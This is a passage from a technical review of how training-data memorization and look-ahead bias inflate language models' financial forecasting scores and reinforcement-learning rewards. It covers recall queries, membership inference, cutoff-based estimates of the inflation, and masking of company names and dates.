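A positive *δ* could have other causes. The company and date effects remove differences in average returns, but not differences in how strongly prices react to news. Markets were unusually volatile in 2020, when LAP was highest, so the same headline may have accompanied larger price moves that year, which alone could make *δ* positive.

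Gao and colleagues answer that *δ* is not significant after the cutoff, with t = 1.06 for returns and 1.35 for capital spending. This is less reassuring than it looks, since *δ* loses significance largely because the later samples are much smaller. The coefficient becomes very large when LAP is almost zero everywhere, so it is better to compare the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in LAP. Calculated from their tables, this effect is about 0.058 percentage points for returns in 2024, close to the 0.067 before the cutoff. For capital spending it is about 0.091, compared with 0.065 before.

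The recall signal P(up) − P(down) still predicts capital spending after the cutoff (t = 2.98), when there is nothing to remember. This predictive power probably reflects lasting differences between companies, since this regression compares companies within an industry instead of each company with its own past. I think the evidence for contamination in the headline forecasts is reasonably good, but the 32% estimate could include some of these other effects.

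The test can also miss contamination. Under the model above, when *μ* and *ε* are independent, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is

(*σ*²ᵤ + *γLσ*²ₑ) / (*σ*²ᵤ + *γ*²*L*²*σ*²ₑ)

where *σ*²ᵤ is the variance of the honest forecast and *σ*²ₑ that of the surprise. If surprises make up 99% of the variation in outcomes, the slope rises from 1 with no recall to 5.5 when *γL* is about 0.09. It then falls, and is back to 1 at full recall, when the forecast simply equals the outcome. Gao and colleagues therefore make it a condition of the test that the slope rises with LAP, and suggest checking this by estimating it separately for different ranges of LAP. The problem is probably smaller for the headlines, where forecasts can only be −1, 0 or +1, but it could matter for a model that forecasts percentage returns.

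### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The simplest method averages the log-probabilities of all the text's tokens. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, often the lowest 20%, because a text the model has not trained on should contain at least some words to which it gives low probability. Other methods adjust for text that is easy to predict even without training on it, for instance by comparing the score with a second model's score or with how much the text can be compressed.

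A developer could try to use such scores to remove training questions that look familiar. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with trading signals in *MemGuard-Alpha* and at first reported large gains. They withdrew that claim in the paper's second version after finding that they had deducted trading costs from the competing strategies' returns but not from their own, and had annualized returns from widely spaced dates as if the dates were consecutive.

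One study scored 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies with seven models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It then tested whether the scores could identify which models had a given date in their training period. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model with the date in training gets a more familiar-looking score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. With the raw scores, the AUC was as high as 0.99. But some models assign higher probabilities to almost any text, and these also tended to have later cutoffs. Adjusting for each model's usual scores reduced the AUC to between 0.487 and 0.537.

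One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to distinguish dates before its cutoff from later ones, with an AUC of 0.93. If memory were the cause, the difference should also appear close to the cutoff, but within three months on either side, the AUC was 0.38. The scores apparently reflected gradual changes in the text over time.

Using the scores as a filter did not help either. The best contamination filter raised the combined models' Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) from 0.22 to 0.37, but leaving out the worst model raised it to 0.38. The detection result matters more to a developer than these figures, because a filter that removes accurate memories should make past performance look worse.

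The study doesn't rule out better results with other texts or larger models. A typical prompt was "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", which stops before the outcome, and that exact wording may never have appeared in the training data. Even a perfect method would establish only that a text was in the training data. That data can include a company's announcement but not the price move that followed, and a model may be able to reproduce the price move even if the announcement was not in its training data.

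### Defaults and bankruptcies

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model, given only a name and a date, can recall whether a borrower defaulted or a company went bankrupt. But researchers already use language models to forecast these outcomes. *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) compares Llama-3.3-70B, the same model that recalled Kodak's rise, with conventional machine learning methods for predicting corporate default.

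The closest evidence concerns credit ratings. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to read earnings calls and estimate the risk that S&P would downgrade the company within twelve months. If the model remembered downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better for calls before the model's training cutoff than for later calls. The difference was small and statistically insignificant.

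This is weak evidence that the model had no memory of the downgrades. The pre-cutoff calls took place from November 2022 to October 2023, and each outcome period covers the year after the call. For a call in October 2023, nearly all of that year came after the cutoff. If the calls were spread evenly, only about half of the outcome period, on average, came before the cutoff. Bankruptcies usually receive more coverage than downgrades, so memory may be stronger for them.

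Defaults are rare, so a direct test would need a different design from the share price query. If 2% of companies default, a model that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time without remembering anything, and its LAP would also be high. A better test would give the model only the company's name and the period, and compare the probability of "yes" for companies that defaulted with that for similar companies that did not. Confident "no" answers can still reflect memory, because training text about a company's activities in 2022 is evidence that it was not liquidated in 2019.

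A model seems unlikely to remember individual household borrowers unless their loan records were published. Some lenders have released records that include repayment outcomes, and a developer training on them should test whether the model remembers those outcomes, as with any other public source.

### Screening reward questions

A developer could adapt the recall query to screen questions before training. Each query needs only one output token, so checking the roughly 5,000 combinations of stock and date in Trading-R1 would take far less compute than generating rollouts for them. The query should ask about the same outcome that the reward measures. Trading-R1's labels combine returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, so asking about the next day's close could miss the relevant memory. The developer should also query the model that is about to be trained, since another model may remember different outcomes.

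*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) screened for remembered outcomes in a study of whether journals later published a set of finance papers. All the outcomes came after the model's cutoff, but an author's website could have mentioned a journal's interest earlier. The researchers therefore asked the model to name the journal for each paper. They excluded one paper whose journal it named correctly, because the journal had received the paper in May 2023 and could have invited a revision before the cutoff.

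When screening many questions, excluding only those that a model answers correctly would bias the training set. Suppose a model remembers nothing about 100 share price moves, guesses "up" for all of them, and 55 shares rise. Removing the correct answers would leave only the 45 falls, and training on those would teach the model to expect falls. A screen based on LAP avoids this problem because it does not use the outcome.

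Such a screen still changes the training set. In Gao and colleagues' headline data, removing every case with LAP of at least 0.95 would discard about 23% of the sample and a much larger share of the cases from 2020, leaving fewer training examples from a market crisis. For capital spending, even a threshold of 0.5 would remove only 2.1% of cases. A developer who needs to keep all the questions could track rewards separately for high and low LAP. If rewards rise much faster on the high-LAP questions, recall is a likely reason, although questions about well-known companies may also be easier to learn from.

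A model may still remember the outcome of a question with a low LAP. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that any recall test gives only a lower bound on what the model has stored, because another prompt may retrieve what the first one did not. The recall query contains a name and a date and allows a one-word reply, while a Trading-R1 training prompt contains pages of news and accounts, and the model writes out its reasoning before it decides. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts bring out more memorized text, which suggests that the training prompt could retrieve more than the recall query.

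The model may also remember related events that help it predict the outcome. For example, it may not remember how an airline's shares moved on a particular day in February 2020 but still remember that air travel collapsed soon afterwards. Asking about the following months, the industry and the company's later history would catch some of these cases. Developers should also repeat the queries during training, because GRPO may strengthen memories that were too weak to detect at the start.

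## Estimating how much memory adds to a score

Recall queries can show that a model remembers an outcome, but not how much the memory improves its scores. Researchers usually estimate the improvement by scoring the model on dates before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better before the cutoff, they attribute the difference to memory.

### The before-and-after check

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) applied this check to simulated trading. Language models acted as the analysts and portfolio manager in an open-source trading program, which divided a portfolio among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla once a month. The first test period, April to September 2021, is well before the cutoffs of two Llama 3.1 models (December 2023) and DeepSeek 3.2 (July 2024). The second, July to December 2024, is after them, apart from an overlap in July for DeepSeek. Holding the five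 stocks returned about 25% in each period. Benhenda subtracts that return from each model's return to get its alpha, and treats a fall in alpha from the first period to the second as a sign of look-ahead bias.

| Model or strategy | Alpha in 2021 (points) | Alpha in 2024 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
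| Buying recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Random positions | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

The last four rows are simple strategies that cannot remember anything, but two of them lost more than 10 points and one gained almost 10. The language models lost more, but it is hard to say how much of their loss was due to memory, because the test covered only five stocks and one six-month period on each side of the cutoff. Benhenda also tested three commercial models, called Pitinf, whose maker aimed to remove all knowledge from after January 2020. Their alpha changed by at most 1.3 points. The Pitinf models are a more informative comparison than the simple strategies because they did the same job as the other language models in the same trading program, but there is still only one result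 per model and period.

More stocks and longer periods would reduce the noise, but they would not fix a problem that Zhang and Stadie found. They tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so it could not have memorized any of the outcomes. They then split these questions into an earlier and a later half, and compared the model's Brier score with that of the crowd's forecast at the time. Relative to the crowd, four of the models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half than on the later half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Anyone running the usual check would have wrongly concluded that these four had memorized outcomes.

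Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that models legitimately know more about dates near their cutoff, and that this knowledge goes stale. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This fits their explanation, because a shorter window leaves less time for knowledge to go stale, but the mix of questions or the quality of the crowd's forecasts may also have changed over the longer windows. Under either explanation, the check gave a false positive for memory.

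The same would happen with financial questions. A model with a December 2023 cutoff has much better information about a company's products, debts and management as of early 2024 than as of late 2025. Adding the latest accounts to the prompt would make up for only part of the difference.

### What scores alone cannot determine

Two mathematical results explain why a better analysis of the same scores would not solve the problem. The first, by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, concerns single answers. They want to know *Y*\*, the answer the model would have given without any later training text, but they observe *Y*, the answer it actually gives, perhaps after an instruction to ignore later events. They prove that whatever *Y* is, *Y*\* could be any of the permitted answers.

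Suppose the model answers "up" and the share did rise. The model may have forecast the rise, or it may have remembered it, in which case it could have answered "down" without that memory. A wrong answer is also ambiguous. The model may have made a forecasting error, or it may have used its memory of what analysts believed at the time to imitate a forecaster of the period. Neither a right nor a wrong answer shows whether memory affected it, because nothing has been assumed about how memory changes an answer. A researcher who makes such assumptions can learn more, but the conclusions then depend on them.

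Zhang and Stadie's result concerns averages. Let *m* be the model's average Brier score on questions from before the cutoff and *m*₀ the average it would have achieved with honest forecasts. The inflation is the amount by which memory has improved the score:

*B* = *m*₀ − *m*

They assume that memory does not make the average score worse and that it has no effect on questions that resolve after the cutoff. They allow honest performance to vary with the date in any way. Since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, all that follows is

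0 ≤ *B* ≤ 1 − *m*

If the measured score is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would make the 0.15 more precise but would not narrow that range.

The upper end is unrealistic because the honest forecasts would have to be certain and wrong every time. If they were at least as good as always answering 0.5, *m*₀ would be at most 0.25 and the inflation at most 0.10. But this is also an assumption, and an overconfident model can do worse than always answering 0.5. Even if the assumption holds, memory may have removed anywhere from none to 40% of the honest error.

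The result also means that similar scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a model is free of leakage. Suppose a model would score 0.21 on the early questions and 0.18 on the later ones without leakage. Leakage that improved the early score by 0.03 would make both scores 0.18.

Scores from after the cutoff measure performance without help from memory, provided they cover enough forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to papers that report results mainly from before the cutoff and use a small later sample to argue that memory made no difference. With only twelve monthly forecasts of whether the market will rise in the later sample, a standard test would reliably detect only a fall in accuracy of about 40 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point fall would take almost 800 later forecasts, even with an unlimited number of earlier ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude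 that if a later sample is large enough to be informative, its results should be the main ones reported.

### The jump at the cutoff

Estimating the inflation therefore requires information from outside the scores, and Zhang and Stadie propose two sources. The first is the cutoff date. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions move further into the future, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the score suddenly worsens at that date, the size of the change would measure the inflation just before it. For example, if the average Brier score is 0.17 immediately before the cutoff and 0.20 immediately after, the estimated inflation is 0.03. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

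The method requires an accurate cutoff date and a mix of questions that does not change abruptly at that date. If an earnings season starts around then, for example, questions about company results may replace easier ones, and the score would change sharply even without leakage.

The jump can also be small even when there is substantial leakage about earlier dates. Some outcomes are practically settled before they become official, such as an election with decisive polls or a takeover that needs only a final signature. If the cutoff falls in between, the model can answer such a question almost as well as one that resolved before the cutoff. Outcomes from just before the cutoff may also have little effect on the model because few people had written about them when the developer collected the text.

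This matters for rewards because most training outcomes are far from the cutoff. Guo and colleagues' training tasks go back to 2011, and a jump in the model's final months of data would reveal little about them. To estimate the inflation over the whole period, one could fit a curve to the scores after the cutoff and extend it backwards to predict what the earlier scores would have been without memory. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on programming problems, the estimated correction ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the shape of the curve and how much post-cutoff data they used. They decided not to report a correction.

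### A clean control model

The second source is another model that cannot have memorized any of the outcomes. Its score also changes between the two periods, but only because of legitimate knowledge and differences between the questions. The difference-in-differences method subtracts this change from the target model's change, leaving the inflation from memory.

| Average Brier score | Before the target's cutoff | After | Change |
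|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.15 | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| Control model | 0.19 | 0.22 | +0.03 |

In this example, the target's score worsens by 0.06 and the control's by 0.03. The estimated inflation is the difference, 0.03, which makes the target's adjusted score on the early questions 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. The control forecasts worse than the target in both periods, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the changes in score.

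The calculation assumes that, without memory, the target's and the control's scores would have changed by the same amount. This may not hold if the control is an old or weak model, because such a model contains little information about either period and so has little recent knowledge to lose. If the target's score without memory would have worsened by 0.05, the inflation is 0.01 and the calculation overstates it threefold. If it would have worsened by less than the control's, the calculation understates the inflation.

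The control must also have no memory of outcomes throughout the test period, not just at the target's cutoff. Suppose memory had improved the control's early score by 0.02. Without memory, the control's score would have gone from 0.21 to 0.22, which would mean that memory inflated the target's score by 0.05 instead of 0.03.

Researchers can partly check these assumptions by comparing how the two models' scores change over dates that neither could have seen, repeating the calculation at dates where there is no cutoff, and trying several controls. None of these checks shows how the target's score would have changed before its cutoff without memory, because memory affects every score from that period.

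### Planted leakage

To check these estimates, Zhang and Stadie used their two copies of Qwen3.5, only one of which had read the outcomes of the planted questions. All these questions resolved before April 2026, which they used as an artificial cutoff. Relative to the crowd, the copy that had read the outcomes scored 0.053 better before that date than after it. Within 90 days on either side, the jump was 0.052. For the other copy, the figures were 0.001 and 0.012. A false cutoff 120 days earlier produced no jump in favor of the earlier period.

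The estimates detected the leakage at the right date but overstated it. Comparing the two copies' scores on the same planted questions puts the average inflation at 0.024, less than half the size of the jump. The estimates were too high mainly because the copy trained on the outcomes had become biased towards "no" in general. This did little harm to its scores before the artificial cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but worsened them by 0.028 after it, where 36% of the outcomes were "yes". A comparison across the cutoff cannot distinguish better early scores from worse later ones. Subtracting the clean copy's change does not correct for this, because that copy did not develop the same bias.

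The experiment also doesn't show that these methods are needed. The clean copy scored about the same before and after the artificial cutoff, so the ordinary before-and-after check would also have given the right answer. The difficult case is a model with both planted memories and a substantial natural decline in knowledge. Zhang and Stadie simulated forecasters with both, and the jump tracked the leakage, but these forecasters were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions.

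The planted documents came late in training. To check whether earlier exposure has similar effects, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models that Wei and colleagues had trained from scratch with and without copies of test questions in the pretraining text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Sixteen copies raised it by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. Inflation therefore rose with repetition, as it had with the planted documents. However, the copies were of general-knowledge and reasoning questions with the answers attached, so the figures do not carry over directly to share prices.

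### Results on leading models

The two methods found much less leakage in current models than the ordinary check suggests. Zhang and Stadie first looked for jumps at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. The controls have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorized many of the same outcomes, but they should not show a jump at the other models' cutoffs. None of the four models had a significant jump at its own cutoff.

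They then compared how five models did on questions from before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did 0.060 better on the earlier questions. Subtracting GPT-5's change reduced this to 0.020, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.063 to 0.074. When they used GPT-3.5-Turbo as a deliberately poor control, the estimate rose to 0.055. None of the other four models showed a significant positive effect. The test is also limited for Qwen3.5 because its developer gives only the year 2026 as its cutoff. Its training text may therefore include outcomes from both periods, and memory that helped equally with both would cancel out.

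These results do not rule out leakage in the models. The smallest effects the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, while the planted memories had inflated scores by only 0.024 on average. The tests would probably have missed leakage of that size.

Zhang and Stadie did find one signal, in GPT-5.5. They compared its forecasts with archived ones that the earlier models GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the questions resolved, and which therefore could not contain remembered outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over them was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a false cutoff in April 2026 also gave a significant jump of 0.030. The largest jump at any date without a real cutoff was 0.048. There is fairly good evidence that something changed at GPT-5.5's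 cutoff, but the experiment with planted leakage is a reason not to attribute all of the 0.078 to remembered outcomes.

The clearest results come from programming problems, whose solutions often appear online soon after a contest. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant drop at the other dates tested. But the same method gave an estimate of −11.9 points for GPT-5, which would imply that memory made it worse. More likely, the controls did better on the newer problems, so the two success rates would have changed by different amounts even without leakage.

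Zhang and Stadie also tried a method that doesn't require a cutoff or questions from both sides of it. If a model partly remembers an outcome, its forecast moves only part of the way towards that outcome, so the forecast correlates with the remaining error. In a test on 300 finance questions, half of them clean, they found this correlation with one way of correcting for overconfidence but could not confirm it with another. The method also fails when the model remembers the outcome fully, because no error remains. They recommend using it only to detect leakage, not to measure it.

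### When training on later data makes forecasts worse

All of this assumes that information from after the as-of date helps the forecast. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* that it usually did not. They studied models whose inputs and outputs are sequences of numbers instead of text. Rahimikia and colleagues had trained five such models on daily company returns, with a separate version of each for every year-end. Chen and colleagues used them to forecast average stock market returns over the following 1, 3, 6 and 12 months in the United States and 13 other countries.

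For a forecast beginning in 2010, for example, they compared the version trained on data through 2009 with the versions trained through 2010, 2011 and 2012. All received the same past returns as input. Among versions trained only on US returns, the one whose training data ended before the forecast began was more accurate for the US market in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast length. Its squared error was typically lower by about 6% of the squared error of a simple historical average. For the other countries, it was more accurate in the typical market in all 20 combinations.

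General improvement or decline between versions does not explain this. Adding one more year of data from before the forecast date reduced the US error by 0.72% of the historical average's error. Adding the next year, which included the period to be forecast, increased it by 5.65%. Investing based on the later versions was also worse, equivalent to losing 1.77 percentage points of risk-free return a year in the United States and 2.14 elsewhere.

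A short calculation shows how later information can do harm. If *e* is the outcome minus the original forecast and *D* is the amount by which the later version changes that forecast, the squared error falls by

2*eD* − *D*²

Suppose the original forecast is 1% and the market returns 3%, so *e* is 2. Raising the forecast by 1 point reduces the squared error by 3. Raising it by 5 points, to 6%, increases the squared error by 5, and so does lowering it by 1 point. In Zhang and Stadie's working model, recall pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome, so *D* is *we*, the formula reduces to their *w*(2 − *w*) rule, and recall can never increase the squared error. In the 14 markets, the later versions often changed their forecasts a lot, but not reliably towards the outcome.

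The training data made a considerable difference. When the models were trained on company returns from around the world, the later versions were slightly better for the US market, by a median of 1.37% of the historical average's error. When Chen and colleagues used models also trained on series describing common investment strategies, the later versions were worse again, by 3.64%. For the other 13 markets, the median effect was close to zero with both larger training sets.

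These models could hardly have memorized anything like a news report of Kodak's share price surge, so the study is not evidence against recall in language models. Rahimikia and colleagues also trained each version independently, so a difference between two versions reflects everything that changed in training, not only the extra year. But the study shows that a training cutoff after the as-of date does not by itself establish that a score is too high. It also shows how badly the before-and-after check can fail. Compared with the versions that stopped in time, the 2009 version was worse by a median of 7.37% on periods covered by its training data and by only 1.53% on later ones, so the check would have shown no sign that it had seen any of the returns.

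### From scores to rewards

With a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², memory raises the average reward by as much as it improves the average Brier score. In the example with the control model, the target earns an average reward of 0.85 on the early questions, of which an estimated 0.03 comes from memory and 0.82 from forecasting. The upper limit of Zhang and Stadie's interval, 1 − *m*, equals the average reward, so the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the reward, from none to all, comes from memory.

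Both estimators work for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, so a developer could apply them to Trading-R1's decision matrix by comparing how the average matrix score changes across the cutoff for the target and for a control. The inflation would then be measured in the matrix's units.

An average inflation of 0.03 could mean 0.03 on every question, or 0.15 on a fifth of them and none on the rest. The average also does not determine how much training changes the model, since training reinforces recall most strongly when half the rollouts recall the outcome and not at all when all of them do. A developer would need to estimate the inflation for separate groups of questions, such as those with high and low lookahead propensity, and check how much the rewards vary across rollouts of the same question.

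Using the untrained base model as the control for a model trained with such rewards can understate how much memory adds to the score. The two models share an architecture, a cutoff and the pretraining text, so the base model may remember the same outcomes. Suppose that the control in the table is the base model, and that memory improves its early score by 0.02, from 0.19 to 0.17. Its score then worsens by 0.05 across the cutoff, compared with 0.06 for the trained model. The difference of 0.01 is only the inflation that reinforcement learning has added. The other 0.02 cancels out, although the developer rewarded that memory as well.

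This comparison can still show whether training has made the model rely more on memory, as long as the early questions were not used in training. If they were, the trained model may have improved on them simply because it was rewarded for the right answers. To estimate how much of the reward comes from memory at the start of training, the developer should treat the base model as the target and compare it with a separate, clean control.

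Rewards also complicate the choice of cutoff. If a model is rewarded on outcomes later than its pretraining text, it learns something about those outcomes too, so only questions that resolve after the last rewarded outcome are certain to be free of leakage.

A suitable control model may be hard to find when the tasks span many years. To cover all of Guo and colleagues' training tasks, it would need a cutoff before 2011. As Zhang and Stadie point out, a model whose cutoff comes before every question may be too outdated to stand in for a current one, so pairs of models that differ only in their cutoffs would allow a better comparison.

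## Hiding the company and the date

Unlike estimating how much memory adds to a reward, masking is meant to stop the model from using that memory. The developer replaces company names, dates and other identifying details in the prompt, so that the model sees the evidence but not which case it comes from. This removes only the cues for recalling the outcome, which remains stored in the model's parameters. Llama could recall the surge in Kodak's share price if the prompt gave the company's name and the date, but if the prompt described an unnamed manufacturer with a new government loan, the model would first have to work out that the company was Kodak.

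Masking is popular in finance research because it is fairly easy to apply and works with the newest models. For a reward to measure forecasting, however, the masked text has to hide the company and the date while keeping the information an honest forecaster would need. Often that information also reveals the company or the date.

### Replacing names and checking the result

The simplest method uses software that recognizes names, places, amounts and dates, and replaces each with a placeholder such as "FIRM_1". The software uses the same placeholder for an item throughout the document, so the reader can still follow which company bought which. But it doesn't change descriptions, which can identify a company as surely as its name.

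Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic developed a more thorough method, which they call entity neutering. One language model replaces the identifying terms and paraphrases the text, and a second model then tries to name the company. The two steps repeat until the second model fails. After the researchers applied the method to more than 500,000 financial news articles, language models identified the companies no more often than by chance. For articles whose company the models could not identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time.

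In an example from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o first turned the headline "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" into a sentence about the likely effect on an unnamed firm, including "market expansion opportunities due to tapping into a new consumer base in Mexico". Masking then changed "Mexico" to "location_x", which hid the country a forecaster could have used to judge the size of the opportunity. It also changed "market" to "market_x" and "consumer base" to "consumer_base_x", although neither term identifies the firm.

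Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking. The model must answer the masked question as it would have if its training text had ended on the as-of date, and its accuracy must be better than chance. Without the second condition, a poor score could mean either that the model has no skill or that the masking removed information it needed. They treat a successful re-identification as proof that the first condition fails, but it shows only that the model could connect the case to what it remembers about the company, which may be nothing useful. A failed attempt at re-identification is weak evidence that the masking worked, because the model may find another clue when it makes the actual forecast.

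### How often models identify masked cases

Masking failed most strikingly on an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a US furniture company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in the chief executive's opening statement and asked GPT-4o to identify the call. It correctly answered Ethan Allen, first quarter, 2018. The masked text still mentioned "design centers", the company's name for its shops, and said that a "change in the tax laws" had helped earnings. The United States had cut corporate taxes at the end of 2017, so GPT-4o may have worked out the company from the first clue and the year from the second.

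They repeated the test on calls from January 2006 to September 2023, all before GPT-4o's training cutoff.

| Company or group | Calls | Company identified | Year identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 74 | 100% | 96% |
| Meta | 49 | 100% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 73 | 100% | 62% |
| Tesla | 56 | 86% | 39% |
| Amazon | 75 | 85% | 31% |
| Largest third of companies | 593 | 66% | 45% |
| Middle third | 586 | 41% | 40% |
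| Smallest third | 466 | 31% | 33% |

GPT-4o also gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 1% of Microsoft's. The Microsoft figure is suspiciously low, since GPT-4o would have scored about 15% by picking the quarter at random whenever it had the right year. A likely explanation is that companies number their quarters differently. Apple's financial year ends in September, so in January it reports its first quarter, which matches the calendar quarter of the call. Microsoft's year ends in June, so in January it reports its second quarter. If GPT-4o used the company's numbering and the answer key used calendar quarters, the test would have marked correctly dated calls as wrong. Masking may therefore hide dates less well than these figures suggest.

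The results seem to contradict those of Engelberg and colleagues, whose method Lopez-Lira and colleagues used. In the full loop, a text like Ethan Allen's should have gone back for another round. The masked excerpt still reads like a spoken statement, so it was probably paraphrased very little or checked by a model weaker than GPT-4o. Earnings calls are also longer than most news articles and contain more clues. The test is strong evidence that masking identifiers in a long document is not enough, but it does not show how a completed loop would have performed.

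Masking worked better on headlines. When GPT-4o was given at least ten masked headlines about one company from the same month, it named the company in 21% of cases overall and 70% for the seven largest technology companies. For headlines from after the training cutoff, the overall rate was 29%, on a much smaller sample. GPT-4o had not been trained on those headlines, so it must have recognized the companies from general knowledge of their businesses. Recognizing a company is harmless after the cutoff, when the model has no outcome to recall, but before the cutoff it could lead the model to recall the outcome.

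Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company in 7.5% of cases among the largest tenth of companies. This is more than five times the rate of random guessing, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues note, but only slightly above the 7.0% it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. The prompts used to train Trading-R1 contain news, accounts and prices, so they are closer to an earnings call than to a single headline.

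Developers could discard the cases that a model identifies. That would remove 66% of the earnings calls by the largest companies and 31% of those by the smallest. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that the remaining cases may still leak, because a model that cannot name a company may recognize its industry. They tested this on headlines rewritten as economic effects, like the Kindle example. GPT-4o had to choose among five broad industry groups, and it was right for 62% of the consumer companies before the cutoff and 59% after it.

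### What else masking removes

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found that within the model's training period, trading on the sentiment of masked headlines worked better than trading on the sentiment of the originals. If masking removed only memory, it should have lowered scores from before the training cutoff. They attribute the improvement to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with how it interprets the news. For example, a model trained mostly on praise of a company might score a bad headline about it too favorably.

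A company's name can also help a model legitimately. In their study of credit downgrades, Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. For a struggling retailer, this suggests deeper trouble, while for a profitable technology company it may suggest tighter control of costs. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

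Removing the names therefore changes a score in three ways, and the difference between the original and masked scores is

original − masked = memory + useful context − distraction

Glasserman and Lin's result means that distraction outweighed the other two effects combined. The benefit from memory could still have been large, but hidden by an even larger distraction effect.

To separate useful context from memory, Wu and colleagues used earnings calls and downgrades from after the model's training cutoff, which it should not have memorized. GPT-4o-mini estimated the risk of a downgrade from each original call, from a version masked by name-recognition software, and from a neutered version. The original gave the best predictions. When all three estimates were included in one regression, those from the masked and neutered versions added nothing statistically significant. The original text was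 also better than masked text for predicting share returns around earnings announcements, for both calls and headlines.

Useful context thus outweighed distraction in their tests, whereas Glasserman and Lin found the opposite. The length of the text cannot explain the disagreement, since both studies included headlines. The choice of language model may explain it, because Glasserman and Lin wrote in 2023, before GPT-4o-mini existed, and a familiar name may distract a better model less.

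Wu and colleagues describe the loss with a simple model. Let *R* be the estimate from the original text and *A* the estimate from the masked text, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is *ρ*, then

*A* = *ρR* + *u*

where *u* is the part of the masked estimate that is unrelated to the original one. Suppose the masked estimate contains no information about the outcome that the original lacks. Its slope in a regression is then *ρ* times the original's, and it explains *ρ*² times as much of the variation in outcomes. A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it would mean losing 36% of the explained variation.

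They then restored one kind of detail at a time. Restoring numbers recovered much of the lost accuracy, as did restoring the names of companies and people. Restoring places and other details recovered less. This makes it hard to design a mask, because names and exact figures are also the easiest way to look up a case.

Wu and colleagues also had the model assess ten credit-risk factors in each version and quote the passage behind each assessment. They attribute about 41% of the loss to cases where the model no longer used the original passage, and the remaining 59% to passages it still quoted but judged differently. Masking that preserves every relevant sentence could therefore still lose a good deal of information.

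Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference in performance between original and neutered text as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. If the difference also includes the effect of losing useful context, the bound is looser but still valid. Distraction or incomplete masking can make it invalid. With incomplete masking, the difference leaves out any memory that still contributes to the masked score.

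Losing context lowers the reward just as bad forecasting does. Suppose half of all layoff announcements come from struggling retailers with an 80% chance of a downgrade, and half from healthy technology companies with a 20% chance. A forecaster who can tell them apart averages a Brier score of 0.16 and a reward of 0.84. With the names masked, the best forecast is 0.5 for every company, and the average reward falls to 0.75. Training then teaches the model to forecast 0.5 after layoffs. If the developer later uses the model on text with names, it may underuse the information in the names.

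Wu and colleagues also propose a way to find the documents that masking distorts most. Their anonymization gap is the absolute difference between the masked estimate and *ρ* times the original one. Calculating it requires no outcomes, and masked estimates predicted downgrades less well when the gap was larger. However, dropping training cases with large gaps could remove the ones where masking helped most. Before the cutoff, the original estimate may include memory, so a large gap could also mean that masking had worked.

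### Earnings forecasts from anonymous accounts

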